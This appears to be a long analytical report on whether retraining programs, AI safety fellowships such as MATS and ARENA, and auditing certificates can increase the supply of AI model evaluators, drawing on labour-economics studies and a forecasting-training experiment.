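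LaunchCode, one of the largest American providers of technology training, has been studied more, but not with a comparable lottery. *Does Course Structure Increase STEM Employment for Women and Underrepresented Minorities* (Chun, Mei and colleagues, 2024) compared three of its free or low-barrier routes into programming, which can all lead to a paid apprenticeship with an employer. The original is a part-time evening course. Women+ adds mentoring by women, and CodeCamp is a full-time course at community colleges with coaches. Women+ students were about twice as likely as similar students on the original course to finish both the course and the apprenticeship. CodeCamp students were about five times as likely to finish the course and twelve times as likely to finish the apprenticeship.

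Those differences are very large, but students who can study full time differ from those who come in the evening after work. Chun and colleagues adjusted for what they knew about each applicant, but that can't fully account for motivation or free time. They also found that CodeCamp students who dropped out got STEM jobs much faster than similar students on the original course. Some may have left because they had found work, so a high dropout rate doesn't always mean that a program has failed.

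An earlier study by members of the same team found that people accepted onto the original course later earned more and were more likely to work in a STEM industry, mainly because of the apprenticeship. Year Up's results also suggest that time with an employer helps. But LaunchCode apprentices had already impressed an employer enough to be taken on. The women in Dare IT's control group had similarly impressed a mentor, and nearly half of them found technology jobs without being mentored.

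## Longer retraining of experienced workers

Most of the programs described so far lasted a few months. Learning to judge whether a frontier model is safe may take much longer, especially for someone from another field. Few providers of long retraining assign places by lottery, so most of the evidence comes from quasi-experiments. These studies follow injured tradespeople, laid-off workers and nursing students, whose new jobs had little in common with AI evaluation. But they show what experienced workers give up to study, which subjects repay the cost, and who is willing to retrain.

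### Danish degrees after a work accident

A Danish carpenter who can no longer do heavy work can go straight into a bachelor's program in construction architecture, but a landscape gardener with a similar vocational qualification has to complete three years of high school first. In *Changing Tracks*, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2025) used this difference in place of random assignment. Danes choose their trade at about 16, and the average accident happens 27 years later, so hardly anyone would choose a trade with an injury in mind.

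The comparison in Humlum and colleagues' 2023 draft is about as convincing as one can be without random assignment. Workers with and without direct access to a degree had similar school grades, earlier earnings and injuries. They also earned similar amounts after temporary injuries, and after permanent ones if they were over 55, when almost nobody goes back to school. If workers with access simply coped better with injury, a gap should have appeared in those cases too. Those with access had done somewhat heavier work, but that should have made it harder for them to recover.

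Ten years after the accident, direct access had raised the share of craft workers who enrolled in a degree by about 10 percentage points. It had also raised average earnings by about 10 percent of what the workers earned before the accident. If access helped only the people who enrolled, the gain per additional student was:

10% ÷ 0.10 = 100% of earlier earnings

The gain is so large because, without a degree, these people would have ended up on disability benefits. About 80 percent of them found work after their studies, and those with jobs earned 25 percent more than before the accident (95 percent confidence interval: about 6 to 44 percent). The degrees take three to four years, and the students spent much of the first six years after the accident in school. The earnings gain lasted to the end of the ten-year follow-up. The government spent about $70,000 per student on tuition and income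 support and got back four times as much in taxes and lower benefit payments.

Humlum and colleagues also estimated that if these people had stayed healthy, the same degrees would have lost the government money and raised their lifetime income by less than 1 percent. The income gain would have been so small because the salary they gave up to study would have canceled out almost all of the later increase.

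Like the healthy workers, most potential AI evaluators, such as security engineers and biologists, already have good jobs, so several years of unpaid study make financial sense only if they lead to a much better one. METR's salaries might be high enough for some, but a shorter course, or one that pays participants a salary, would suit many more.

The new occupation also has to fit the person. Danish nursing assistants can go directly into a nursing degree, but few enrolled after an injury, and access to the degree did not improve their employment. Nursing, too, is physically demanding. The craft workers who succeeded chose degrees that used what they already knew, and many construction workers became construction engineers. Humlum says in the American Economic Association's *Rebuilding careers* (2025) that he and his colleagues saw no craft workers or coal miners taking programming courses.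 These findings support recruiting AI evaluators from neighboring fields.

### Nursing places by lottery

Some California community colleges had more qualified nursing applicants than places, so they admitted students by lottery. Grosz (2020), in *The Returns to a Large Community College Program*, studied the lotteries at one large program. Because admission was random, the evidence is nearly as good as a planned trial's, although it covers only one college. The associate's degree normally takes two years, and applicants usually need college science courses before they can apply. Enrolling raised earnings by 44 percent and the share of people working in health care by 19 percentage points.

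Grosz's later paper, *Community Colleges and Careers*, matched the applicants to public records of nursing licenses. Enrolling raised the share with an active license within three years by 59 percentage points, a larger effect on entry to an occupation than any of the shorter programs had. By the seventh year the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Applicants who lose one lottery can enter another or apply elsewhere, so many of them probably became nurses a few years later.

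A program for AI evaluators could have the same effect, bringing people into the field several years early without making it much larger in the long run. Those years would be valuable while companies are looking for their first outside auditors. But counting all the graduates as permanent additions would overestimate the future supply.

California's colleges later replaced many of the lotteries and waiting lists with selection by grades, work experience and similar criteria. *Admissions Policies, Cohort Composition, and Academic Success* (Grosz, 2023) compares colleges before and after the change, which they made at different times. Students admitted under the new criteria had better academic records but were no more likely to finish the program or pass the licensing exam. Choosing the strongest applicants may therefore add little once all of them have met a sensible minimum standard. However,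 graduation and exam results can't show whether these students became better nurses, and a fellowship for evaluators would need to be judged by how well its fellows evaluate AI.

Nursing is also an unusually favorable case for long training. The law requires nurses to have a license, and a nursing degree qualifies graduates to take the licensing exam. AI evaluators have no such license, so two years of study would be a much riskier choice for someone who wants to become one.

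### College courses after a layoff

Laid-off workers who go to college usually take the same courses as other students. In *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) summarize their research on about 65,000 people in Washington State who lost their jobs between 1990 and 1994, generally after at least three years with their employer. About 15 percent completed a community college course around the time of the layoff, but they earned only 0.6 of a year's credits on average, and very few finished a degree or certificate. The estimates for a full year of study are therefore based on data that include many people who completed less than a year.

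| One academic year of courses | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings gain, all courses | 9% | 13% |
| Earnings gain, more quantitative courses | 14% | 29% |
| Earnings gain, all courses, age 35 and over | 7% | 10% |
| Return to the student per $1 of cost, under 35 | $3.88 | $4.52 |
| Return to the student per $1 of cost, 35 and over | $2.27 | $3.05 |
| Return to society per $1 of cost, under 35 | $2.04 | $2.04 |
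| Return to society per $1 of cost, 35 and over | $1.34 | $1.49 |

The returns are calculated on the assumption that the earnings gain lasts until retirement, and they vary greatly by subject. Brookings (2016) reports that, in this research, courses in health care and in technical fields such as math and science raised earnings by about $1,600 a year, compared with $800 for other training. For men aged 35 and over, the less quantitative courses cost society more than they brought in. These courses made up about half of the credits men completed and nearly two-thirds of those women completed. The technical results are more relevant to evaluators, who need statistics and programming, but a community college course in these subjects is well below the level that METR or AISI expects.

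The largest cost of study was often lost pay. Full-time students under 35 earned about 60 percent less than similar laid-off workers who were not studying, and older students about 75 percent less. Jacobson and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits, because some people may have enrolled only after a long, unsuccessful search for work. Potential evaluators would usually be leaving a job, so they would give up pay they were already earning, and much more of it. An engineer who gave up 75 percent of a $200,000 salary for a year would lose $150,000, far more than most courses charge.

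Jacobson and colleagues compared laid-off workers in Washington who took courses with those who took none, using their earnings before the layoff and after the courses. No lottery or admission rule decided who enrolled, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. To account for this, they allowed each person to have a different level of earnings and a different trend, which removes the effect of lasting differences in ability and of a career that was already rising or falling. It can't remove a difference that first appears at the layoff, for example if the people who enrolled were those who could not return to their old industry.

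Dynarski, Jacob and Kreisman (2018), in *How important are fixed effects and time trends*, tested these adjustments on records of about 31,000 community college students in Michigan. Compared with students who had similar recorded characteristics, certificate holders appeared to gain $2,428 a quarter in earnings. Comparing each person's own earnings before and after reduced the estimate to $904, and also allowing for each person's earnings trend reduced it to $807. For an associate degree, allowing for these trends raised the estimate from $1,877 to $2,344. A provider of evaluator certificates that compared its graduates with other people in the field could easily overstate its effect roughly threefold.

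The federal Trade Adjustment Assistance program offers laid-off workers more support. It pays for training and extends unemployment benefits for people who lose their jobs because of foreign competition, if a government investigator agrees that this was the cause. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) compares workers whose cases went to lenient investigators with workers whose cases went to strict ones. Investigators get cases largely by chance, so the two groups are similar, but the first was more likely to get help. Approval raised workers' total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

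This design is strong, but it measures the combined effect of the benefit payments and the training. Its results also apply mainly to borderline cases, since any investigator would approve the clearest ones. Humlum and colleagues note that Hyman found no increase in formal degrees, so the result is weak evidence about long courses that end in a degree. The fading gain is still a reason to doubt plans that assume one period of retraining will last a whole career.

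Earlier evaluations of the same program were less favorable. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which urged Congress to let the program expire, cites an official evaluation from 2012 and three earlier ones that found no improvement in participants' employment. None of the four assigned workers to the program by lottery. Workers in industries losing to imports may have worse prospects than other unemployed people with similar records, which would make the program look ineffective. Hyman's comparison largely avoids this problem because everyone in it had applied for the same help.

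### Who enrolls and who finishes

Older workers rarely start long courses. In Denmark, about 30 percent of injured workers in their 20s and 30s went back to school, but only 7 percent of those in their 40s and almost nobody over 50, according to the American Economic Association. In Washington, the chance of enrolling also fell steadily with age. A simple calculation by Jacobson and colleagues explains part of the decline:

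net gain = yearly gain × [1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*N*] ÷ *r* − cost

Here *r* is the interest rate and *N* is the number of years the person will use the training. Suppose a course costs $10,000, including lost pay, and raises earnings by $2,000 a year, and the interest rate is 2 percent. A 30-year-old with 35 working years left gains $40,000 in today's money, while a 50-year-old with 15 years left gains $15,700. But evaluation methods may go out of date long before either person retires. If the training were useful for only five years, both would lose about $600.

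Age had much less influence on whether people finished. Once enrolled, older men in Washington were about as likely as younger ones to complete at least one course. More than 80 percent of the injured Danes who began a degree completed it, about the same share as among Danish students generally. In the TechHire trial, only half of the people who started a course finished it, although the courses were much shorter. The Danes had stronger reasons to continue, and many received about $2,700 a month while they studied, as much as they would have received in disability benefits, compared with about $900 for ordinary Danish students.

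Workers who retrained also tended to have stronger educational backgrounds. Among men aged 35 and over in Washington, 55 percent of those who took courses had some education beyond high school, compared with 43 percent of those who did not. The Danes who enrolled because they had direct access had better school grades and more educated parents than other injured workers. Potential evaluators tend to be well educated, so they should find long study easier to complete than most laid-off workers, but they probably also have more to lose by leaving work.

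Humlum and colleagues estimate that about 39 percent of injured Danes in their 40s would gain financially from a degree, far more than the share who enrolled, though the estimate is imprecise. Student counselors and caseworkers told the researchers that many older workers did not know about the opportunities. If so, telling people about courses and vacancies should help.

*Closing the Mismatch* (Leduc and Tojerow, 2025) reports an experiment with 100,000 recently unemployed people at Forem, a Belgian public employment service (Dejardin, 2025, *Evaluation d'une expérimentation menée au Forem*). Some of the job seekers received information about occupations that were short of workers and about training for those occupations. They looked for more jobs in those occupations, and participation in general skills courses rose by 6 percent. But neither enrollment in training for the shortage occupations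 nor employment rose.

News reports about METR's salaries and unfilled posts provide similar information. On this evidence, such reports may attract applications and interest in introductory courses without persuading many people to retrain. However, the Belgian job seekers were unemployed and came from many backgrounds, and a personal invitation to a skilled security engineer could work much better.

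An Austrian experiment with 11,000 job seekers had more success. *What Prevents Job Seekers from Training?* (Lehner and Schwarz, 2026) reports that information raised enrollment and completion by 18 to 27 percent, and that people who received it tended to choose more ambitious programs. Employment did not rise overall, but it did rise among those who completed their training. Completion was not randomly assigned, so this difference may exist because those who finished were more capable or determined.

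Even if people enroll, the courses may not lead to the jobs. Burlat's *Training for Jobseekers* (2026) examined training aimed at shortage occupations during the pandemic and the recovery, and found that it mostly had no significant medium-term effect on whether people worked in those occupations.

### Workers in jobs exposed to AI

Recent studies of retraining and AI mostly concern people whose jobs AI could take over. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) linked records of government-funded training in the United States to measures of how many tasks in each occupation AI could do. The highly exposed trainees were most often customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025).

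In the first version of the study, AI-exposed workers who trained for "AI-intensive" occupations had earnings gains 29 percent smaller than those who chose more general training, according to the abstract quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025). An occupation counted as AI-intensive if AI could do many of its tasks, so the category includes office clerks. Few if any of these trainees were preparing to test frontier models, so the result doesn't show that training for jobs in AI fails.

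A revised version, which covers 1.9 million periods of training from 2012 to 2024, is more encouraging. Hyman and colleagues estimate that training raised the earnings of highly exposed workers by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022 to 2024. They attribute the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI. In the first version, they had stressed the tight labor market of those years, when employers were less selective.

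The comparison group consisted of similar workers who sought help from the same system but received only job search assistance. People who choose training may be more ambitious than those who don't, or may have picked a course with a job in mind. The earlier randomized trial of training funds under the Workforce Investment Act found no detectable gain, so these differences could explain part of the newer result. But that trial increased training only a little and took place before the rise that Hyman and colleagues describe, so both findings could be right.

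Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, reach a less hopeful conclusion from more than 23 million records of the same federal program between 2017 and 2023. Participants rarely moved into work that was harder to automate, and many returned to their old field. Most of the successes were wage gains, which may only have been a recovery from unusually low earnings. Jacobs and Canedy measured how routine a job's tasks are, while Hyman and colleagues measured what AI can do, and these measures can differ greatly for office work. Jacobs and Canedy's records also include many people who received no training, whom Hyman and colleagues used only for comparison.

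## Fellowships and certificates for AI evaluators

People with good jobs in security or machine learning rarely have reason to leave them for a degree. The programs that now lead into AI safety work take much less time, from one week to four months, and mostly admit people who already have some technical background. In that respect they are closer to Dare IT's programs in Poland than to Per Scholas or a nursing course. They teach evaluation only as part of a general preparation for AI safety research and policy.

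### Four fellowships and courses

MATS, a nonprofit based mainly in Berkeley and London, gives each fellow 12 weeks of research under a mentor from an AI company, a research group or a policy organization. ARENA runs a five-week course in London on the engineering behind AI safety research, and the first week is an optional refresher. BlueDot Impact runs free online courses that people can take in one intensive week or part-time. Anthropic pays its fellows to spend four months on a research project with one of its researchers as mentor, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

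Entry is very competitive, except at BlueDot. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application records, counts about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for the summer 2026 fellowship. ARENA has reported both 30 and 35 offers for its latest course. Anthropic originally announced a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people.

| Program | Time | Intake | Share admitted | Support for each participant |
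|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, full time | About 120 offers, summer 2026 | About 5% | $19,200 stipend, up to $48,000 for computing, housing, meals |
| ARENA | 4 or 5 weeks, full time | 26 finished, summer 2026 | 5% to 6% | Free housing and food |
| BlueDot Impact | 25 to 40 hours | More than 10,000 people since 2021 | 76% in 2022 | Free course |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, full time | 10 to 15 people in the pilot | Not stated | $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing |

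Many other fellowships admit fewer than 3 percent of applicants, as Żurek (2026) reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

MATS and Anthropic both take people who have never worked in machine learning, and Anthropic does not require publications, according to Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Still, neither program is for beginners. MATS gives applicants a reasoning test and, for its empirical research track, a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors then often add their own interviews and tests. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's latest course, 12 had a doctorate or were studying for one, and eight had already done AI safety work or research.

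An Anthropic fellow costs roughly $125,000 in stipend and computing over four months, more than four times what Year Up spent on a participant for a whole year. The most expensive MATS places cost about $67,000 before housing, meals and staff. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200 for ARENA. If that paid for three courses of 28 people, each place cost about £9,700. The MATS and Anthropic figures aren't purely training costs, because some of the money pays for research that may be useful even if it trains nobody.

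### How much of the teaching concerns evaluation

ARENA spends one week on evaluating language models. Participants work out how a model might cause harm, write test questions with a model's help, and build agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. As in the rest of the course, they attend a morning lecture and then program in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. Participants rated their competence in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it, the highest final score among the three main technical subjects.

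These are participants' own ratings, and other answers in the same survey are less favorable. Only one of the 26 participants chose the evaluation week as a favorite. Some wanted more explanation of what makes an evaluation strong or weak, including how to choose a baseline and judge statistical significance. Participants thought they could have learned the evaluation material alone in 1.3 weeks, against 3.3 weeks for the material on reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards). People in a control group could therefore teach themselves much of this subject. However, one participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to get the studying done, which a person working alone might well lack.

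MATS fellows learn by doing research, and what they learn depends on their mentor. Some mentors work on capability evaluations, so a fellow can spend the full 12 weeks designing one. Others work on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), theory, policy or founding new organizations. More than 80 percent of the fellows who apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding get it, which gives some of them time to complete a larger project. Anthropic's fellows mostly use openly available models and public interfaces. That suits red-teaming and evaluation research, but it gives fellows less practice at interpreting a company's internal records, which auditors also have to do.

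BlueDot's courses cover AI strategy, technical safety, governance and biosecurity. They are even shorter than Dare IT's portfolio program. They can help a biologist or a security engineer learn the field's vocabulary and decide whether to enter it, but they hardly prepare someone to do an evaluator's job.

### Where graduates go

MATS reports that 75 percent of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In an earlier advertisement, it put the share at about 80 percent of 446 fellows. If about 446 people finished before 2026, then about 335 now work in the field. MATS does not say how many of them test, attack or audit models. The program would have supplied about 33 evaluators in four years if one in ten did such work, and about 110 if one in three did.

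The other programs' figures are no easier to use. When ARENA's summer course ended, six of its 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began, so it can't take credit for these jobs. Six more were being considered for jobs, and ARENA attributes two of those opportunities to the participants' time in its London office. This claim is more modest and more believable than those most training providers make. But ARENA published these results soon after the course, and eight participants were still applying.

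BlueDot advertises that 25 percent of its graduates reach "impactful roles" within six months. Applied to all 10,000 of its alumni, that rate would mean 2,500 people, but BlueDot also says on its website that a few thousand people in total are working to make AI go well. The rate may cover only people who completed recent courses, or include people who already held such roles. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute among its alumni's employers, but doesn't give numbers. The published result for the Anthropic Fellows is that more than 80 percent of one early cohort produced papers. Anthropic tells applicants that it doesn't guarantee anyone a job.

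Counts of people in "AI safety" also depend on what the term includes. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, three people said they worked on AI capabilities, two of them on Anthropic's pretraining team. One described that job as alignment work too. None of the three would count as an evaluator. Adding the programs' totals would also count some people more than once. Christopher Clay traced the careers of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, and about a fifth had done at least one other fellowship.

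### How much of a placement rate comes from selection

None of these four programs has published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not get in. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), by an evaluation specialist with no connection to the programs, reviewed the public reports of 17 programs, including these four. None had published results from a lottery, a matched control group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort started.

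In an unpublished analysis, ARENA's staff compared applicants near the admission cutoff. They say that attendance made a difference, but add that employers may treat a place on the course as a sign of quality. Ryan Kidd of MATS says that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, has also examined MATS's impact in detail without publishing the results. The evidence may therefore be stronger than what has been published, but outsiders cannot check it.

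Without a comparison, a placement rate of 75 percent fits very different effects. If 30 percent of equally promising applicants would have entered the field without MATS, the program added 45 specialists for every 100 fellows. If 65 percent would have, it added only 10. At $67,000 a place, the cost per added specialist would be about $149,000 in the first case:

$67,000 ÷ 0.45 ≈ $149,000

In the second it would be $670,000, well above the top of METR's pay range. The fellow's research output would offset some of this cost.

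Several facts suggest that selection accounts for a good part of the rate. In a survey of MATS alumni, 30 percent of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this keen are the most likely to have found another way into the field. Of the 342 people BlueDot admitted in 2022, 18 worked on AI safety when they applied and 123 did two years later. But BlueDot thought its course had changed the careers of only about 20 of these additional 105 people, those who had shown no interest in such work when they applied. The other 85 already wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot believed it had helped them do so sooner or more effectively.

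BlueDot's estimate of 20 depends on its reading of application forms and survey answers. The field also grew quickly in those two years, so the news, rather than the course, could have drawn in some of the 20. But some of the 85 might have given up without the course. BlueDot still attributes less than a fifth of the visible increase to new entrants, and few providers publish anything so candid.

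In Dare IT's mentoring trial, selection accounted for more than half of the gap between mentored women and the applicants no mentor chose. MATS mentors choose from a far larger and more competitive pool, so their fellows would probably have even better prospects without the program than Dare IT's mentees would have had without mentoring.

However, no program can predict very accurately who will do well, and if admission were mostly guesswork, fellows and rejected applicants would have similar prospects. *MATS fellow selection* compares scores on a coding test with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. In all three cohorts, the scores predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with the ratings. Everything in the applications together explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. The ratings cover only people who got in, so they can't show how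 the rejected applicants would have done. A coding test can screen out weak programmers without distinguishing among the strong ones who remain.

BlueDot found something similar with a less selective course. In its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, 14 percent of the applicants it had rated most highly submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12 percent of the other participants. The top-rated group was also no more engaged, perhaps because many had demanding jobs. Many rejected applicants may therefore be about as able as those admitted, although these results don't show who would have found an AI safety job without help.

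### A comparison the programs could make

Thomas-Walters proposes using that uncertainty in a quasi-experiment. Programs already score applicants, so a researcher could compare how many of those just above and just below the admission cutoff work in AI safety 18 months later. Most of the outcome data would come from LinkedIn profiles and conference proceedings, and no program would have to change its admissions. Programs would need past applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their scores this way.

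A selection cutoff can help measure a fellowship's effect only if it changes applicants' chances of becoming fellows. In summer 2026, MATS gave applicants to its empirical track a combined score and passed about the top 600 on to mentors. The mentors almost never ranked anyone from the bottom of that group, so applicants just above the cutoff were hardly more likely to become fellows than those just below it. Comparing the two would find no effect even if the fellowship were excellent.

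The more useful line is the one between the last people to receive offers and the 63 or so on the waiting list. Suppose a researcher compared the 60 lowest-ranked fellows with those 63, and about half of each group had AI safety jobs after 18 months. The margin of error on the difference would be:

1.96 × √(0.25/60 + 0.25/63) ≈ 0.18

A single cohort could therefore miss an effect of 10 or 15 percentage points. Four cohorts of that size would cut the margin to about 9 points. MATS runs more than one cohort a year, so it could reach four fairly soon, and smaller programs could pool their data, as Thomas-Walters suggests. Each mentor ranks a separate set of applicants, so researchers would also need to compare people within the same mentor's list. Some people on the waiting list will have got a place later or joined another fellowship, which would shrink the measured effect.

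Some organizers object that a comparison of applicants near the admission cutoff misses the few outstanding participants who they expect will account for most of a program's value. This criticism is fair, but it makes the programs' case harder to prove, because outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed anyway. A lottery among strong applicants would measure the program's effect on the outstanding ones too.

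Kidd doubts that a lottery would be worth it. He thinks the most advanced AI may be only a few years away, so giving a top mentor a slightly weaker fellow could be a serious loss, and the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. MATS also depends on mentors who volunteer their time and want to choose whom they teach. Dare IT's mentors were also volunteers, and nearly all accepted a random draw between the two candidates they had chosen. A researcher with an unusual specialty may see a bigger gap between first and second choice than those mentors did. But 2,200 people applied to MATS, so most mentors could probably find more than one they would be happy to work with.

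### What placement counts leave out

A stronger reply to the charge that the programs merely select good people is that they get those people into the field sooner. Kidd says this is MATS's main aim, though it also tries to bring in people who would never have come otherwise. In MATS's 2024 survey, 10 percent of alumni said the program had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. If oversight plans need auditors within a year, getting a capable person into the field six months early is worth paying for. This effect can also be measured, as in Athey and Palikot's revised analysis of the Polish trials, which used the time until a first technology job as an outcome.

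Mentoring may also help employers. Late in 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said they relied most on references from people they trusted who had worked with the applicant. They found these references more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellowship mentor can give such a reference after watching the fellow work for three months. Some employers still found three months too short to tell who could work independently, while others wanted four-week trials so they could see more people.

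*Where do MATS alumni go?* analyzes a 2025 opt-in survey in which former fellows reported what had helped them. They mentioned research or technical skill most often (32 times), but they also mentioned a stronger résumé (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). When ARENA's participants were asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, they mentioned skills and knowledge 18 times and personal connections 12 times. People who had a good experience are more likely to answer such surveys, and respondents may not know which of these things got them hired. But the importance of contacts fits the results of the Polish mentoring trial.

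Contacts and references help the person who gets hired more than they help the supply of evaluators, because a reference that only decides between capable applicants adds nobody to the field. The employers MATS interviewed said they lacked senior people to supervise juniors, and better references would not create more supervisors. References, like Dare IT's portfolio projects, add people mainly where employers can't otherwise tell who is capable. Thomas-Walters notes that finding out how often that happens would require asking employers whom they would otherwise have hired. None of the 17 programs has published anything on this.

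A placement count can also miss a program's largest effects. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research after taking part in MATS, says the company would not exist without the program. Apollo evaluates AI models, so he created jobs for many evaluators but counts as only one placement. MATS says about 10 percent of its alumni have helped found an AI safety organization. But founders' accounts are weak evidence of what would have happened without the program, and a new organization may hire many of its first staff from older ones.

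### Certificates in AI auditing and governance

Certificates reach a different group, mostly people who already check how organizations manage their technology. ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors, introduced one called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. Candidates must already hold an established qualification, such as ISACA's own for systems auditors or an American accounting license. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions on AI governance and risk, AI operations (including methods of testing AI systems), and auditing tools and techniques.

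The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, launched its AI Governance Professional credential a year earlier. It requires no particular degree or experience. The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions on the basics of AI, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how an organization should oversee the systems it builds or buys.

Neither exam requires candidates to test a model. A person could pass either one by knowing what red-teaming is for and when a company should do it, without having broken a safeguard or found a fault in an evaluation's results. That is reasonable for the jobs these certificates serve. For example, a company that buys an AI hiring tool needs someone to ask whether the supplier tested it and who is responsible if it fails. On a frontier audit, someone with ISACA's certificate could usefully examine decision records and internal controls while colleagues test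 the model.

An exam can test practical work, as it does for the OSCP, a cybersecurity certificate whose candidates get almost 24 hours to break into a set of computers and another day to write a report on how they did it. A similar exam for evaluators might give candidates a model, a faulty test of it and the test transcripts, and ask them to find the fault and explain what the results show. It would cost more to run than a multiple-choice exam, and the examiners would have to replace it often as models improved and answers leaked. Employers such as METR already do something similar in their work trials, but each has to run its own.

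No randomized trial has evaluated either AI certificate, and in trials of retraining programs such as TechHire, the programs often increased credentials without raising earnings. ISACA's candidates already have a profession, so its certificate might help them take on AI work at their current employer. A rise in the number of certificate holders would be a poor measure of how many people can test a frontier model.

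### The extra year of study for accountants

Only a compulsory certificate can shut people out of a field, and the accreditation program that Brundage and colleagues propose could become compulsory in practice if companies or regulators accepted only accredited auditors. American accountancy is the best-studied example of a profession raising its entry requirement. Starting with Florida in 1983, almost every state came to require 150 college credit hours for a certified public accountant (CPA) license. A bachelor's degree normally takes 120, so the rule added about a year of study. Candidates still had to pass the same national exam.

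Because states adopted the rule at different times, *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) could compare states that had adopted it with states that had not yet done so. The rule reduced the number of people entering the profession by about 15 percent and kept out strong candidates as well as weak ones. Accountants who entered under the rule did no better on career measures of quality than those who entered without it, left public accounting at about the same rate, and wrote about as well.

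Part of the reason is probably that many states let candidates fill much of the extra time with courses of their choice, so the rule tested whether people could afford another year of college more than whether they could audit a company. Able graduates with good alternatives could choose a different career. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter, 2024) found that the number of new accountants from minority groups fell about 13 percent more than the number of other new accountants.

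Potential AI evaluators have even better alternatives than accounting graduates, so requiring a year of approved courses might deter a larger share of them. The requirement would be hardest on people coming from security, biology or accounting, who would have to study before they could earn anything from AI work. If accountancy is a guide, the people it kept out would not all be weak candidates.

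The comparison is limited because accountants already had to pass a demanding exam, so the extra year came on top of a minimum standard. AI auditing has no such standard, and introducing one might improve quality a good deal by excluding people who cannot do the work at all. Barrios also measured quality mostly through careers, which would not reveal an accountant who regularly missed fraud. His results are evidence against adding hours of study to a working exam, but not against the exam itself.

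Several states have since relaxed this requirement. Ohio passed a law in January 2025 that lets candidates with a bachelor's degree qualify through two years of work experience and the exam, without the fifth year of college. Accreditation for AI auditors could likewise combine a practical exam with a period of supervised audits. That would spare newcomers a year without pay, but they would need experienced auditors to supervise them, and AI auditing has very few.

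## Whether training improves judgement itself

Most of the trials so far measured jobs and earnings, which are only a rough guide to how well an evaluator judges AI models. Psychologists have tested whether training makes judgements more accurate, and one of their most thorough experiments used forecasts of world events.

### An hour of training for forecasters

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran four forecasting tournaments of about nine months each. One of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and chose some of them at random for a training module that took no more than an hour. The module taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average independent estimates, and to watch for common biases such as overconfidence. Trained and untrained volunteers then chose from the same 100 to 150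 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They answered with probabilities, which they could revise until the question closed.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, they took the difference between the forecast and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), squared it, and added up the squares. Suppose that a forecaster gives the missile test a 70 percent chance, and so a 30 percent chance of not happening. If the test takes place, the score is:

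(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, an even bet always scores 0.5, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 2, so confident mistakes worsen the score sharply.

| Tournament | Trained forecasters | Control group | Improvement in average Brier score |
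|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

All four differences are statistically significant but modest. If the control group's forecast for an event that did happen scored 0.40, a 10 percent improvement would lower the score to 0.36, which is equivalent to giving the event a 58 percent chance instead of 55 percent. Still, few one-hour courses have any measurable effect on people's work months later. In each tournament, the trained group was ahead at both the start and the end. The researchers revised the training every year and kept returning volunteers in their original groups, so the results don't show how long the effect of a single hour would last.

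The figures cover only people who attempted more than 30 questions, which could bias the comparison if training affected who kept answering. Trained forecasters also updated their forecasts more often in the first year, and this extra effort explains a small part of their advantage. Taking part in an earlier tournament did not by itself make people significantly more accurate, so a year's practice seems to have helped less than the hour of instruction.

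Mellers et al. (2014), who analyzed the first two tournaments, found that training improved calibration, so that events given a 70 percent chance happened closer to 70 percent of the time. Working in teams also helped. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a separate program in which about 30 minutes of training raised accuracy by 0.56 standard deviations. The control group read popular articles about forecasting, so the gain did not come just from reading about the subject. The gains in the Good Judgment Project work out to about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations.

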